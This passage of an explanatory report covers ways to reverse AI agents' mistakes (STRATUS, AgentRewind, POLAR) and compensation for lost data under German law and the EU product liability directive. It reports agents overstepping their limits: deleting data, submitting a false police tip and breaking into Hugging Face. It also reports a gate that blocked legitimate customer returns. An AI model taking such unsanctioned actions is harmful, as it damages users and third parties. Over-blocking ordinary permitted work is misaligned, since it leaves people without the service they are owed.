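The guarantee has two limits. First, Chen and colleagues describe the severity levels in the middle of a transaction as hidden because the other agents never see them, but customers do. When severity reaches 30, people may be unable to pay or log in, and restoring the earlier state does not complete their failed purchases. Second, the state that STRATUS restores is itself a failure. Returning severity to 15 puts customers back where they were during the outage, but their rightful position is to have a working service.

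The measure also covers only what someone has chosen to monitor. In one test problem, a service was running the wrong program. All its parts appeared healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS caught this because it checks alerts and the health of each part and also sends test requests before it declares a repair finished. All of these checks might miss corrupted customer records, and then the transaction that corrupted them would commit.

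### Results on two benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which researchers break emulated cloud services and ask agents to fix them. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in AIOpsLab, while the next best agent on the same model solved 46.2%. In ITBench, it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with a published 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. STRATUS was slower and more expensive, largely because it kept trying after a failed attempt. Its average time in AIOpsLab was 812 seconds, compared with 223 for the runner-up.

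To find out how much the undo agent contributed, they ran the system without it:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% | 50% |
| Retries without undoing failed attempts | 23.1% | 50% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On 13 problems in AIOpsLab, the full system solved nine and the version without undo solved three. Without undo, failed repairs apparently left the service in such a bad state that later attempts were unlikely to succeed. The difference is large, though 13 problems is a small sample.

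Undo did not change the success rate on ITBench. In eight of the problems, the fault went away when the agent restarted the failing parts, so there was little damage to reverse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong setting. They argue that undo is still valuable because an agent's actions can have side effects that trigger no alert. This argument holds for failed attempts, since the undo agent reverses everything in them. But if a repair with the same side effects succeeded, the system would commit it and the side effects would remain.

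Neither benchmark involves real customers. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review published in November, finds that the evidence for this and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. Little is known yet about how well such an undo agent would work on a live service with paying users.

### Returning an agent to an earlier point

STRATUS restores the system that an agent works on. An agent's context, the text containing its instructions, earlier reasoning and the results it has seen, can also go wrong. If the context still describes the abandoned attempt after a rollback, the agent may act on files that no longer exist.

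Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentRewind*, a system that returns an agent's context and files to the same earlier moment. At each decision, it saves a checkpoint dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the agent's context and sₜ is the state of its files. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint to return to. Before returning, it writes a short note on what it has learned, such as which setting destroyed the data. AgentRewind then restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

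One of their test cases compares this with the alternatives. An agent had to repair a library of astronomy software and produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately broken, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. But it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote all six with valid images.

One agent carried on and created new broken files to replace the six originals. The library correctly rejected them, but their contents did not match the originals. A second agent restarted from the beginning after each failure. This restored the original files every time but erased its finished repairs to the library, and it never met all the requirements in 26 restarts. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the point just before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, recovered the six originals and completed the task.

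Zhuang and colleagues also made a benchmark of 82 long engineering tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. When they turned off file restoration but kept the other parts, success fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewind at all. A likely reason is that the agent's memory was rewound but its files were not.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers designed, where the success rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The first benchmark also gives the agent feedback on the first requirement it has failed to meet. In ordinary work, an agent often has no such signal to go back. It may also have made network requests or called outside services, which AgentRewind cannot reverse because it restores only the files in the agent's workspace.

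Checkpoints in commercial coding tools have similar limits. Anthropic added them to Claude Code in September 2025 so that users could return the code, the conversation or both to an earlier point. At launch they covered only the edits the agent made with its own editing tools. They did not cover the user's edits or the effects of terminal commands, so they could not restore a file that the agent had deleted from the terminal. Anthropic advised people to keep using version control, which stores a project's history separately. Checkpoints of this kind would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was on another company's machines.

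### Checking for a way back before acting

An agent could also look for a way to undo an action before taking it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a gate that does this for agents in customer service. A human expert first lists every tool that can change something and puts it in one of five tiers. Each tier has a rule for a reversibility score between 0 and 1:

| Tier | What the tool does | Score |
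|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has an exact inverse | w |
| 2 | Has an inverse that works while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | Can be compensated for at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| 4 | Uses something up for good | 0 |
| 5 | Has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight w is the expert's confidence in the entry. When the agent proposes a series of actions, POLAR searches backwards for a series of steps that would undo them, and scores that series by its weakest step. If the score is below 0.80, POLAR blocks the actions. Suppose w is 0.95 for a booking that the airline can cancel for a fee. If the expert counts the fee as a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If the loss is 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking.

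Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated airline, retail and telecom services. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 comparisons with an agent that had no gate. The score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks. The larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks, where POLAR blocked its attempts to process returned goods 150 times. Customers often return goods, so many of those requests were probably legitimate, and processing them would have been right even if it could not be undone.

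Even the airline gains may come simply from blocking changes. Kang and colleagues tested a version that recognised only exact inverses. No airline tool had one, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised the average score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. They accept that they have not shown POLAR to be better than an agent that mostly refuses to act, and they point out that task scores do not measure how much harm the gate prevented. Because POLAR never tries out the undo steps it finds, a high score also does not prove that those steps would work.

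### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes by whether anyone can undo them. Their paper is about users who change their instructions while an agent is working, but the classes also apply when the agent has made a mistake. In their notation, W is the state of the world outside the agent, exec(a) is the effect of carrying out action a, ∘ means "after", and id means no change.

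- **Idempotent (I):** exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a), and the action does not modify W. An example is reading a file.
- **Reversible (R):** there is an action a⁻¹ such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state.
- **Compensable (K):** there is no exact inverse, but there is an action comp(a) that leaves W in a state acceptable under the new instructions. Cancelling a ticket for a fee is an example.
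- **Irreversible (X):** no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. An example is deleting unique data that has no backup.

The formula for the first class covers more actions than the written description does. Switching on a setting twice has the same effect as switching it on once, so it satisfies the formula, but it changes the world. Zhai and colleagues treat setting a flag as reversible. The condition that W stays the same separates the two classes.

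A hypothetical agent at a small consultancy shows how the classes work in practice. In one afternoon it edits a price list, adds a client to the customer database, pays a £1,200 invoice, emails the client a quotation, and deletes a storage volume that it takes for an old test copy. That evening the manager finds out that the agent was following the wrong instructions.

| Action | Class | How to undo it | What may remain |
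|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the price list | R, if someone kept the old version | Put the old version back | Quotations that staff have sent using the edited prices |
| Adds a client record | R, until something else depends on it | Delete the record | Invoices or reminders that other programs created from it |
| Pays the invoice | K if the supplier will refund it, X if not | Ask for the money back | Bank fees, and the time without £1,200 |
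| Emails the client | K | Send a correction | The client's knowledge of the first price, and some embarrassment |
| Deletes the volume | R during a delay before final deletion, X afterwards if there is no other copy | Cancel the deletion | Work that staff could not do while the volume was missing |

An action's class can therefore change with time or with other people's decisions. The deleted volume may move from R to X after 48 hours, and the payment may do so if the supplier declines to return the money. POLAR's second tier, which covers inverses that work only under some condition, handles this better than a fixed label.

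Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of available tools in classes I and R. For these five tools it is 0.4 if the volume disappears at once and 0.6 if the hosting company delays the deletion. The agent is no better in the second case, which illustrates their main argument that an unavoidable cost follows from what the tools can do, not from how well the agent plans. Once the quotation has gone out, even a perfect agent has to send a correction. The ratio is crude, though, because it counts tools rather than uses, so sending one email gives the same figure as sending a thousand.

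They also give a rule for how far to go back. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and returns to just before it. If the invoice was the first mistake in the consultancy's case, the price list and the client record can stay. In tests with simulated tools, this rule produced work about as good as a full restart while discarding 14.6 times fewer steps. But the algorithm then reverses or compensates every later step, even correct ones, so the client could receive an apology for an accurate quotation.

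The definition of a compensable action also omits the interests of people other than the user. A compensation counts as successful if the result is acceptable under the user's instructions, even if it is unacceptable to the client who received the email or the supplier who had to arrange a refund. *Restitutio in integrum* is meant to restore the position of the person who suffered the harm, and here that person may not be the user.

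### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

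This is a clear example of an external effect. Anthropic could return the agent, its context and its files to the second before it pressed the button, and the police would still have the tip. The only remedy left is a compensating action, telling the police that the tip is false. How much that helps depends on how soon it happens. A retraction within minutes might arrive before anyone has opened the tip. After two months, detectives who believed it could have spent many hours on it or questioned an innocent person, and a retraction would undo neither. The tip in Philadelphia happened to be labeled as spam, which probably limited the harm.

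*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an agent to affect the outside world should also state how to compensate for that action, though it acknowledges that this is not always possible. A rule covering a form on a police website might at least name the person to call, but somebody would still have to notice the mistake. Anthropic's other response was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which helps to prevent a repeat but does not repair any harm already done.

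### Other people's work on the changed data

Undo becomes harder when several agents or people use the same data. Suppose an agent at the lamp shop wrongly records a delivery of ten lamps, and the stock figure goes from 0 to 10. A second agent then sells six lamps to customers, which leaves 4. Subtracting the false delivery now gives a stock of −6. Restoring the snapshot from before the delivery gives 0, which is correct, but it also erases six real orders. With either kind of undo, the shop still has to buy six lamps or refund the customers.

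STRATUS avoids part of this problem by letting only one of its agents make changes at a time. This lock applies to STRATUS's own agents, so if a human engineer changed the same service during a transaction, restoring the recorded state could erase the engineer's work. Chen and colleagues list the lack of support for simultaneous changes as a limitation.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests a more precise method. Each task would have an identification number, and every system the task touches would record its changes under that number. To abort one agent's task, the software would revert only that agent's changes, using a snapshot where the system keeps versions and a compensating action where it does not. This would save the six orders in the lamp shop. It would not fix the negative stock, because the sales were the second agent's own changes, even though they depended on the first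 agent's mistake. The paper leaves some questions open, including when to roll back and when to let an agent repair the problem.

### When the recovery causes new damage

An agent that tries to recover from an error can do further harm. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a remote system completes an action but the connection drops before the agent receives confirmation. For example, an agent that charges a customer for a subscription renewal and gets an error message cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

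In their main experiment, two small Llama models ran 12 kinds of task, once normally and once with this fault. The agents completed 83.54% of the tasks without the fault. On the tasks they could do normally, they recovered correctly from the fault only 46.72% of the time. When they simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53.33% of trials. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between completing tasks and recovering from the fault in larger commercial models.

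A well-known safeguard is to attach a unique code to each request so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats. This eliminated duplicates in the three tasks whose receiving systems supported such codes. Most of the other systems did not support them, and overall the duplicates fell only to 45.42%. As with Railway's deletion command, the most effective protection was in the receiving system, which the agent's user usually does not control.

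Undoing an action involves the same uncertainty. If an agent cannot determine whether it paid an invoice, it has no basis for deciding whether to request a refund. A wrong guess may lead it to claim money it never sent or leave a supplier with an unintended payment.

It may also choose the wrong undo step. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), agents whose developers simply instruct them to recover have to infer from the conversation and their tool descriptions which action compensates for each earlier one, and what inputs it needs. For example, refunding an order requires an order number, and an agent that picks the wrong one gives money to a customer who was owed nothing while the first customer is still waiting. The paper proposes a system that keeps track of which action compensates for which, so that the agent does not have to work this out during a failure.

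### Mistakes in an agent's memory

Many newer agents keep notes between tasks, such as a customer's preferences or a supplier's bank details. A mistake in these notes can cause harm long after the agent made it. If an agent wrongly records that a supplier has changed banks, it may pay three invoices to the wrong account over the following month. Correcting the note protects the next payment, but recovering the first three requires a record of which payments relied on the note.

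*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored information, most of them from 2023 to 2026. It describes rollback as the rarest capability and finds that far more of the research is about storing and retrieving information than about correcting or removing it. The survey is selective and covers published research, so the agents that companies use could be better or worse in this respect.

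Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's owner should be able to trace any commitment the agent makes in the outside world to the stored information that led to it. Without that link, a company that finds a false note in its agent's memory can delete it but cannot tell whom it has harmed. They also list rollback as a new target for attackers. For instance, restoring an agent's old memory could bring back a permission that its owner had since withdrawn.

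## Compensation for lost files: a German judgment and the new EU rule

When deleted files are impossible or very expensive to recover, the owner may seek compensation from whoever destroyed them, and a court then has to decide what the files were worth. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, did this on 9 December 2008 (VI ZR 173/07). A 12-year-old boy had caused the loss, but German courts could apply the same rules on compensation to the maker of an AI agent. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on defective products, which covers AI systems, adds a further claim for the loss of private files.

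### From €347,000 to €322

The facts come from the text of the judgment in Haufe's *Verlust von Daten auf betrieblich genutztem Computer*. The plaintiff ran an engineering firm that planned industrial control systems. On 22 March 1997, a freelancer for the firm brought his son along, and the boy tried to install a game on the firm's computer. Soon afterwards, the firm found that most of the data on the hard disk was gone or unusable. It had no backups.

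In a first lawsuit, the courts in Frankfurt held that the father and son owed the owner 70% of his loss. The owner had to bear the other 30% because of the missing backups. This ruling became final in 2001, and a second lawsuit dealt with the amount.

| Stage of the second lawsuit | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's claim | 70% of DM 1,218,058.50 | About €436,000 |
| Regional court | 70% of the cost of restoring the files (DM 968,977.12) and of a new hard disk | €346,966.31 |
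| Appeal court | 70% of a new hard disk (DM 900) | €322.11 |
| Federal Court of Justice | Errors in the appeal court's reasoning | The appeal court had to decide again |

The appeal court thought it unreasonable to make the father and son pay nearly a million marks to restore the data. It compared that cost with the data's economic value, which it measured by what the owner had spent on rebuilding files and would sensibly spend in future. It awarded nothing for the data because it thought the owner had not given enough detail about his spending over the previous ten years.

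The Federal Court of Justice overturned this decision but did not set an amount itself. More than eleven years after the boy used the computer, the owner's compensation was still undecided.

### Restoration before money

Section 249 of the German Civil Code requires whoever is liable to put the victim in the position they would have been in without the harm, through restoration in kind where possible. The owner of a damaged thing may instead claim the cost of restoration and arrange the work himself. Section 251 sets out when the liable person must instead pay the value of what the victim lost.

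For lost files, a court should therefore ask:

1. Can someone restore the files? If so, the wrongdoer owes the restoration or its cost under section 249.
2. If restoration is impossible, the wrongdoer owes the value of the files under section 251(1).
3. If restoration is possible but the cost is out of proportion, the wrongdoer may pay the value instead under section 251(2).

Restoring files can cost far more than they are worth. A firm might need €50,000 to re-enter an archive that it consults twice a year, and lose only €5,000 by doing without it. Under Section 251(2), the wrongdoer does not have to pay the larger sum.

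The Federal Court of Justice said the appeal court should have found out which files could be restored before going to the third question. If a drawing still existed on paper, for example, an employee could enter it into the computer again. The owner could then claim the cost of that work, even though the new file would, strictly speaking, be a replacement.

Other files may have had no surviving original. An engineer could design the same control system again from scratch, but the Federal Court of Justice doubted that this would count as restoration. Producing a new work to replace a lost, unique piece of skilled intellectual or creative work is not automatically "restoration" in the legal sense. For example, an author who loses the only manuscript of a novel can write another with the same plot, but it will be a different book.

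For such files the owner can claim only their value, regardless of whether recreating them would be disproportionately expensive. This can leave the owner with much less money. The rule is reasonable for a novel but harder to apply to technical work. Two engineers who follow the same specifications may produce nearly identical plans for a simple machine, and a court would have to decide when such plans are unique.

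The appeal court had also made the owner prove too much. A wrongdoer who wants to pay only the value has to prove that restoration is disproportionate or impossible. The owner only has to supply facts that the wrongdoer could not know, such as which drawings survive on paper. So if an AI agent deletes a company's archive, the agent's maker cannot simply point to a large repair bill and leave the company to justify it.

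### The value of a working archive

The appeal court awarded nothing because it treated the value of the data as equal to the money spent on replacing it. The owner said he had rebuilt only the files that clients asked for because he could not afford to do more. On this approach, a poor victim's data would be worth less than a rich victim's because the poor victim could not pay to rebuild it.

The Federal Court of Justice held that the value also depends on how far the missing files disrupt the firm's work. The owner had explained that his plans stayed useful for years, because customers rebuild, repair and extend their plants. Drawing a new plan takes far more effort than changing an old one. The appeal court should have estimated the extra time and staff needed to draw new plans, with an expert's help if necessary.

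Past rebuilding work could still serve as evidence. The owner said he had rebuilt about 300 files in ten years, roughly 10% of the total. This implies that he had lost around 3,000 files and that the regional court had allowed an average of about DM 323 per lost file. He also listed which employees had restored plans for which projects, and when.

The hours the firm's own staff spent restoring the files counted toward compensation even if the firm had paid no extra wages for them. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned that a wrongdoer should not benefit because the victim's own staff did the repairs. It distinguished this work from time spent only on assessing the damage or settling the claim out of court.

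The method of calculation can greatly change the award. In an invented example, a firm loses the files for 3,000 drawings, of which 1,000 survive on paper. Re-entering those costs €40 each, or €40,000. Recreating the other 2,000 would cost €500 each, or €1 million, but judging by its records, the firm will probably need only 100 of them, which would cost €50,000. A court following the 2008 reasoning might therefore put the loss at €90,000 and award €63,000 after a 30% deduction. If it counted the full cost of all 3,000 drawings, the award would be €728,000 after the same deduction.

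The estimate of 100 drawings could easily be wrong. If the firm turns out to need 300, it will have to cover the difference, since a court normally sets the amount only once. The uncertainty doesn't justify awarding nothing, though, because a judge may estimate a loss under German procedure, much as English courts do.

### How backups change a claim

Section 254 of the Civil Code reduces compensation when the victim's own fault contributed to the harm. The boy made the files unusable, but a backup would have made the loss temporary, so the owner shared the responsibility.

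The 30% deduction was already final when the case reached the Federal Court of Justice. The court could not reconsider it, so 30% is not a fixed rate for missing backups. A court today might well deduct more from a business, because automatic backups are cheaper and more common than they were in 1997. PocketOS, whose newest usable backup was three months old, would probably face some deduction under German law.

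Having a backup also reduces the claim, for the simpler reason that there is less to repair. Suppose a firm would need €10,000 to rebuild its files without a backup, or €200 for a technician to load one:

| | Without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of restoration | €10,000 | €200 |
| Wrongdoer pays | €7,000 | €200 |
| Owner bears | €3,000 | Nothing, apart from the usual cost of keeping backups |

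The owner has a good reason to keep backups, but the wrongdoer gains most from them. In this example the backup saves the wrongdoer €6,800, and nobody reimburses the owner for the backup subscription. A maker whose customers all keep good backups also has less financial reason to stop its agent from deleting files.

### Liability without fault for software

A German victim who has no contract with the wrongdoer usually has to prove that someone was at fault. This is difficult when an agent deletes files by itself, because its maker may have taken reasonable care. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes the need to prove fault in claims against manufacturers. It replaces a 1985 directive and counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Under the new directive, a company that provides an AI system is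 a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large may expect, so a mistaken deletion does not by itself prove a defect. An agent may be working as it should when it deletes a folder because its user named the wrong one, but it is much more likely to be defective if it deletes a folder nobody mentioned.

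Several rules make it easier for the victim to prove a claim. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The victim does not have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for this easier standard. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

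The recitals, which are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, address two arguments AI companies might raise. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that an agent may delete files would not be a complete defence. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers also cannot limit this liability by contract, so the caps in software contracts, which could have left PocketOS with only a few months' fees, would have no effect on a claim under the new rules. If a faulty model makes the agent defective, the victim may be able to claim from both the company that sells the agent and the company that supplied the model.

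Article 2 applies the new rules to products placed on the EU market "after" 9 December 2026, and Article 21 keeps the old rules for products placed on the market "before" that date. An agent that went on sale in the summer of 2026 stays under the old directive, but a substantial modification can bring it under the new one, and that modification may come through a software update or the AI system's continuous learning. A product launched on 9 December itself seems to fall under neither article, although one of the recitals suggests that the new rules are meant to cover it.

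### Which lost files the directive covers

Article 6 limits compensation to three kinds of damage, and only a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company, can suffer them:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

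The third kind is new. Victims can claim all material losses that result from the damage, and recital 20 includes the cost of recovering or restoring data in these losses. They can claim compensation for non-material harm only as far as national law allows.

Under Recital 20, losing data "does not automatically result in a material loss" if the victim can get it back at no cost. For example, the victim may have a backup or be able to download the data again, or a company may restore or recreate data that is temporarily unavailable.

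The exclusion of professional data is broader than the exclusion of professional property. An owner can claim for a laptop used for both work and private life, but not for a spreadsheet used for both household bills and business accounts. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 22 that they want to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

The directive does not cover most of the deletions that have attracted attention. PocketOS is a company, and it used its database for business. William Baude is a natural person, but his lecture notes were professional data, and Dropbox had kept a copy. An online shop that loses its order records would have no claim either.

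Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury, damaged property or destroyed data. For example, an agent might order the wrong goods for its user without deleting or damaging anything. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear losses from an AI agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. Privacy violations and discrimination also do not trigger liability by themselves, though victims may have claims under other laws.

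### Family photographs and freelance files on one laptop

In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator in Hamburg buys an AI agent in 2027 and asks it to remove duplicate files from her laptop. The agent also deletes her family photographs, work folder and address book, none of which contained duplicates. A court finds the agent defective.

She had 6,000 photographs. An online storage service still has 4,500 of them, which she downloads for free. A data recovery firm charges €600 and retrieves another 1,200, but the last 300 are gone. Rebuilding her translations and glossaries takes 35 hours of her time, valued at €40 an hour. Meanwhile, she misses a job that would have earned her €2,000. Her address book contains both friends and clients, and rebuilding it takes time worth another €100.

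| Loss | Amount | Position under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 photographs that she downloads again | €0 | Probably no material loss |
| 1,200 photographs that the recovery firm retrieves | €600 | Covered |
| 300 photographs that nobody can recover | No market price | A claim, but probably worth little |
| Translations and glossaries | €1,400 | Excluded as professional data |
| The missed job | €2,000 | Excluded, because it follows from the loss of professional data |
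| Address book | €100 | Excluded, because she uses it partly for work |

The directive covers €600 of the €4,100 in losses that can be priced, or about 15%, and her best claim is for the files that matter least to her income.

The 300 photographs also show the limits of the German rules. If her parents have prints of some of them, scanning the prints would be restoration, and the manufacturer should pay for it. The others cannot be restored, so she can claim only their value, and strangers do not buy other people's family snapshots. She may be more upset about these pictures than about everything else together, but German law allows payment for non-material harm only where a statute provides for it, and the loss of treasured photographs is not normally covered. To be compensated for her distress, she would need to have suffered a medically recognised illness, which counts as personal injury.

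The manufacturer might also argue that she should have backed up the 1,500 photographs missing from the online service. The directive permits a reduction for the victim's own fault. The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), applies section 254 of the Civil Code to these claims. A 30% deduction would reduce her €600 to €420. It is unclear whether a court would make a deduction, since people expect less of a private person with holiday pictures than of an engineering firm.

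The same bill applies the Civil Code's rule on restoration costs to destroyed data. That rule mentions only injury to a person and damage to a thing. Lawyers can argue about whether a file is a thing, but the bill makes that question irrelevant for private data.

The translator can still sue for her work files outside the directive, either under her contract with the agent's seller or by proving that someone was at fault. Under the reasoning of the 2008 judgment, she could count the 35 hours she spent rebuilding the files, even though nobody paid her for them, and the court would have to consider how the missing glossaries slowed her later work. But she would have to establish liability without relying on the directive, and the contract might cap what she can recover.

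### Germany is ready and Austria is late

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the German parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and the public consultation ended on 12 November, but the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December.

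The delay could matter to victims because a directive generally cannot create duties between private parties until a country has passed its own law. An Austrian who loses photographs to a newly released agent in mid-December might have to rely on the old product liability act, which was not written to cover lost data. The victim could ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for its delay, but both are harder than an ordinary claim. Austria's draft would apply to products placed on the market after 8 December, which would also resolve the doubt about products launched on the 9th.

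Januschewsky, who builds software and runs a small business in Austria, advises other developers to prepare as if the new rules already applied, because Austria has little freedom to change them. Countries can adopt stricter or more lenient rules only where the directive permits it. However, each country decides how to calculate compensation and whether to award it for distress, so the loss of the same 300 photographs could lead to different sums in different countries.

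### The dispute over a separate AI liability law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability does not cover. It would have made claims based on fault easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

The withdrawal was still controversial when the European Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already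 had a full set of rules in its AI Act and needed less regulation.

Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the Commission partly on practical grounds, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and that no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability.

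Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, says that a fine under the act punishes a company without compensating its victims. He is right about the act, and Kokalari's argument does not rebut this point. If a regulator fined the maker of the translator's agent, the translator would still have to pay for her lost files.

The product liability rules are a better answer, but only for private data. Compensation for the translator's work files depends on the kind of claim that the withdrawn proposal was meant to make easier. Under that proposal, she would still have had to show fault, and some limits in her contract would have remained, but she would have had less to prove about how the agent came to delete the files.

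Van Sparrentak's point about testing points to another gap in the new directive. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which could protect a company whose experimental agent damages an outsider's data before release. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

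Some in the industry may accept new rules. Stanciuc cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Altman did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. A framework limited to cyberattacks would not help someone whose own agent deletes their files by mistake.

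### When someone else restores the data for free

Recital 20 also raises a problem of fairness. Suppose a defective agent deletes a family's photographs from a storage service. The service spends €2,000 of an engineer's time recovering them and charges the family nothing. The family seems to have no material loss, so the agent's maker pays nothing. If the family had hired a recovery firm for €2,000, the maker would have had to pay the bill. The defect and the damage are the same in both cases, but the maker saves €2,000 in the first because the service didn't charge the family.

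Legal scholars disagree about whether damages should follow the victim's actual loss in this way. By the usual measure, the family has no loss once it has recovered its photographs for free. Paying it €2,000 would make it richer than if the deletion had never happened, which compensation is not supposed to do.

Robert Stevens argues in *Torts and Rights* (2007) that part of a damages award stands in for the right that the wrongdoer violated. The amount of that part depends on the value of the right at the time of the wrong, so later good luck does not reduce it. On this view, the maker should pay the family for the destruction of its files even if someone recovers them the next day.

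English courts have supported both sides. In *Burdis v Livsey* (2002), the Court of Appeal let the owner of a damaged car recover the cost of repairs, even though the agreement under which a company had paid for them was unenforceable, because the car had lost value at the moment of the crash and later events did not change that. But in *Dimond v Lovell* (2000), the House of Lords refused to award a driver the cost of a replacement car she had hired under an unenforceable agreement, because she never had to pay for it.

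Deleted files could fit either case. If the only copy is damaged and an engineer has to reconstruct it, the files resemble the crashed car. If an intact copy was available, the owner has only lost access for a time, and it is harder to say that anyone destroyed something of value. Recital 20 treats both situations alike, although reconstructing the files costs money and downloading a copy costs almost nothing.

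English law has another reason not to let the wrongdoer profit. Courts generally do not deduct charitable gifts from an injured person's damages. In *Parry v Cleaver* (1969), Lord Reid explained that, otherwise, only the wrongdoer would gain from other people's kindness. Friends might also stop giving if they knew that their money would benefit the wrongdoer. A storage company might similarly hesitate to rescue its customers' data if its work only reduced the damages another company owed.

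This reasoning does not apply when the wrongdoer carries out the restoration. If the agent's maker recovers the photographs at its own expense, it has provided restoration in kind, and charging it for the recovery would make it pay twice.

When a third party restores the files, the fairest solution is probably for the maker to reimburse it. The family would have its photographs and no windfall, the storage service would get its €2,000 back, and the maker would pay for the damage its product caused. This fits Steel's view that a wrongdoer must still serve the goal of the duty it broke. The storage service has already achieved that goal for the family, but the maker has not contributed to it.

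The directive makes such reimbursement difficult. It lets someone who has taken over a victim's claim, such as an insurer, sue in the victim's place. But if the family has no loss because the files were restored for free, the family has no claim for the storage service to take over. The service would then need a basis in national law for seeking reimbursement.

A court could avoid this result by reading recital 20 narrowly. The recital says only that there is not "automatically" a material loss, and the directive lets each country decide how to calculate compensation. A German court could also build on the 2008 judgment, in which the Federal Court of Justice refused to let the wrongdoer benefit from the efforts of the victim's own staff. The later court would have to extend that principle to a helpful outsider, a step the Federal Court of Justice did not have to consider.

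## Reversing automated trades: Quoine v B2C2

Cancelling a trade gives something back to one side by taking it from the other, whereas restoring deleted files rarely takes anything from anyone else. If the other side was entitled to keep what it received, cancelling the trade wrongs that side.

In Singapore in April 2017, Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, cancelled trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. B2C2, the trading firm that had profited from them, sued for breach of contract. It won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the contract ruling (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020).

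### How the trades came about

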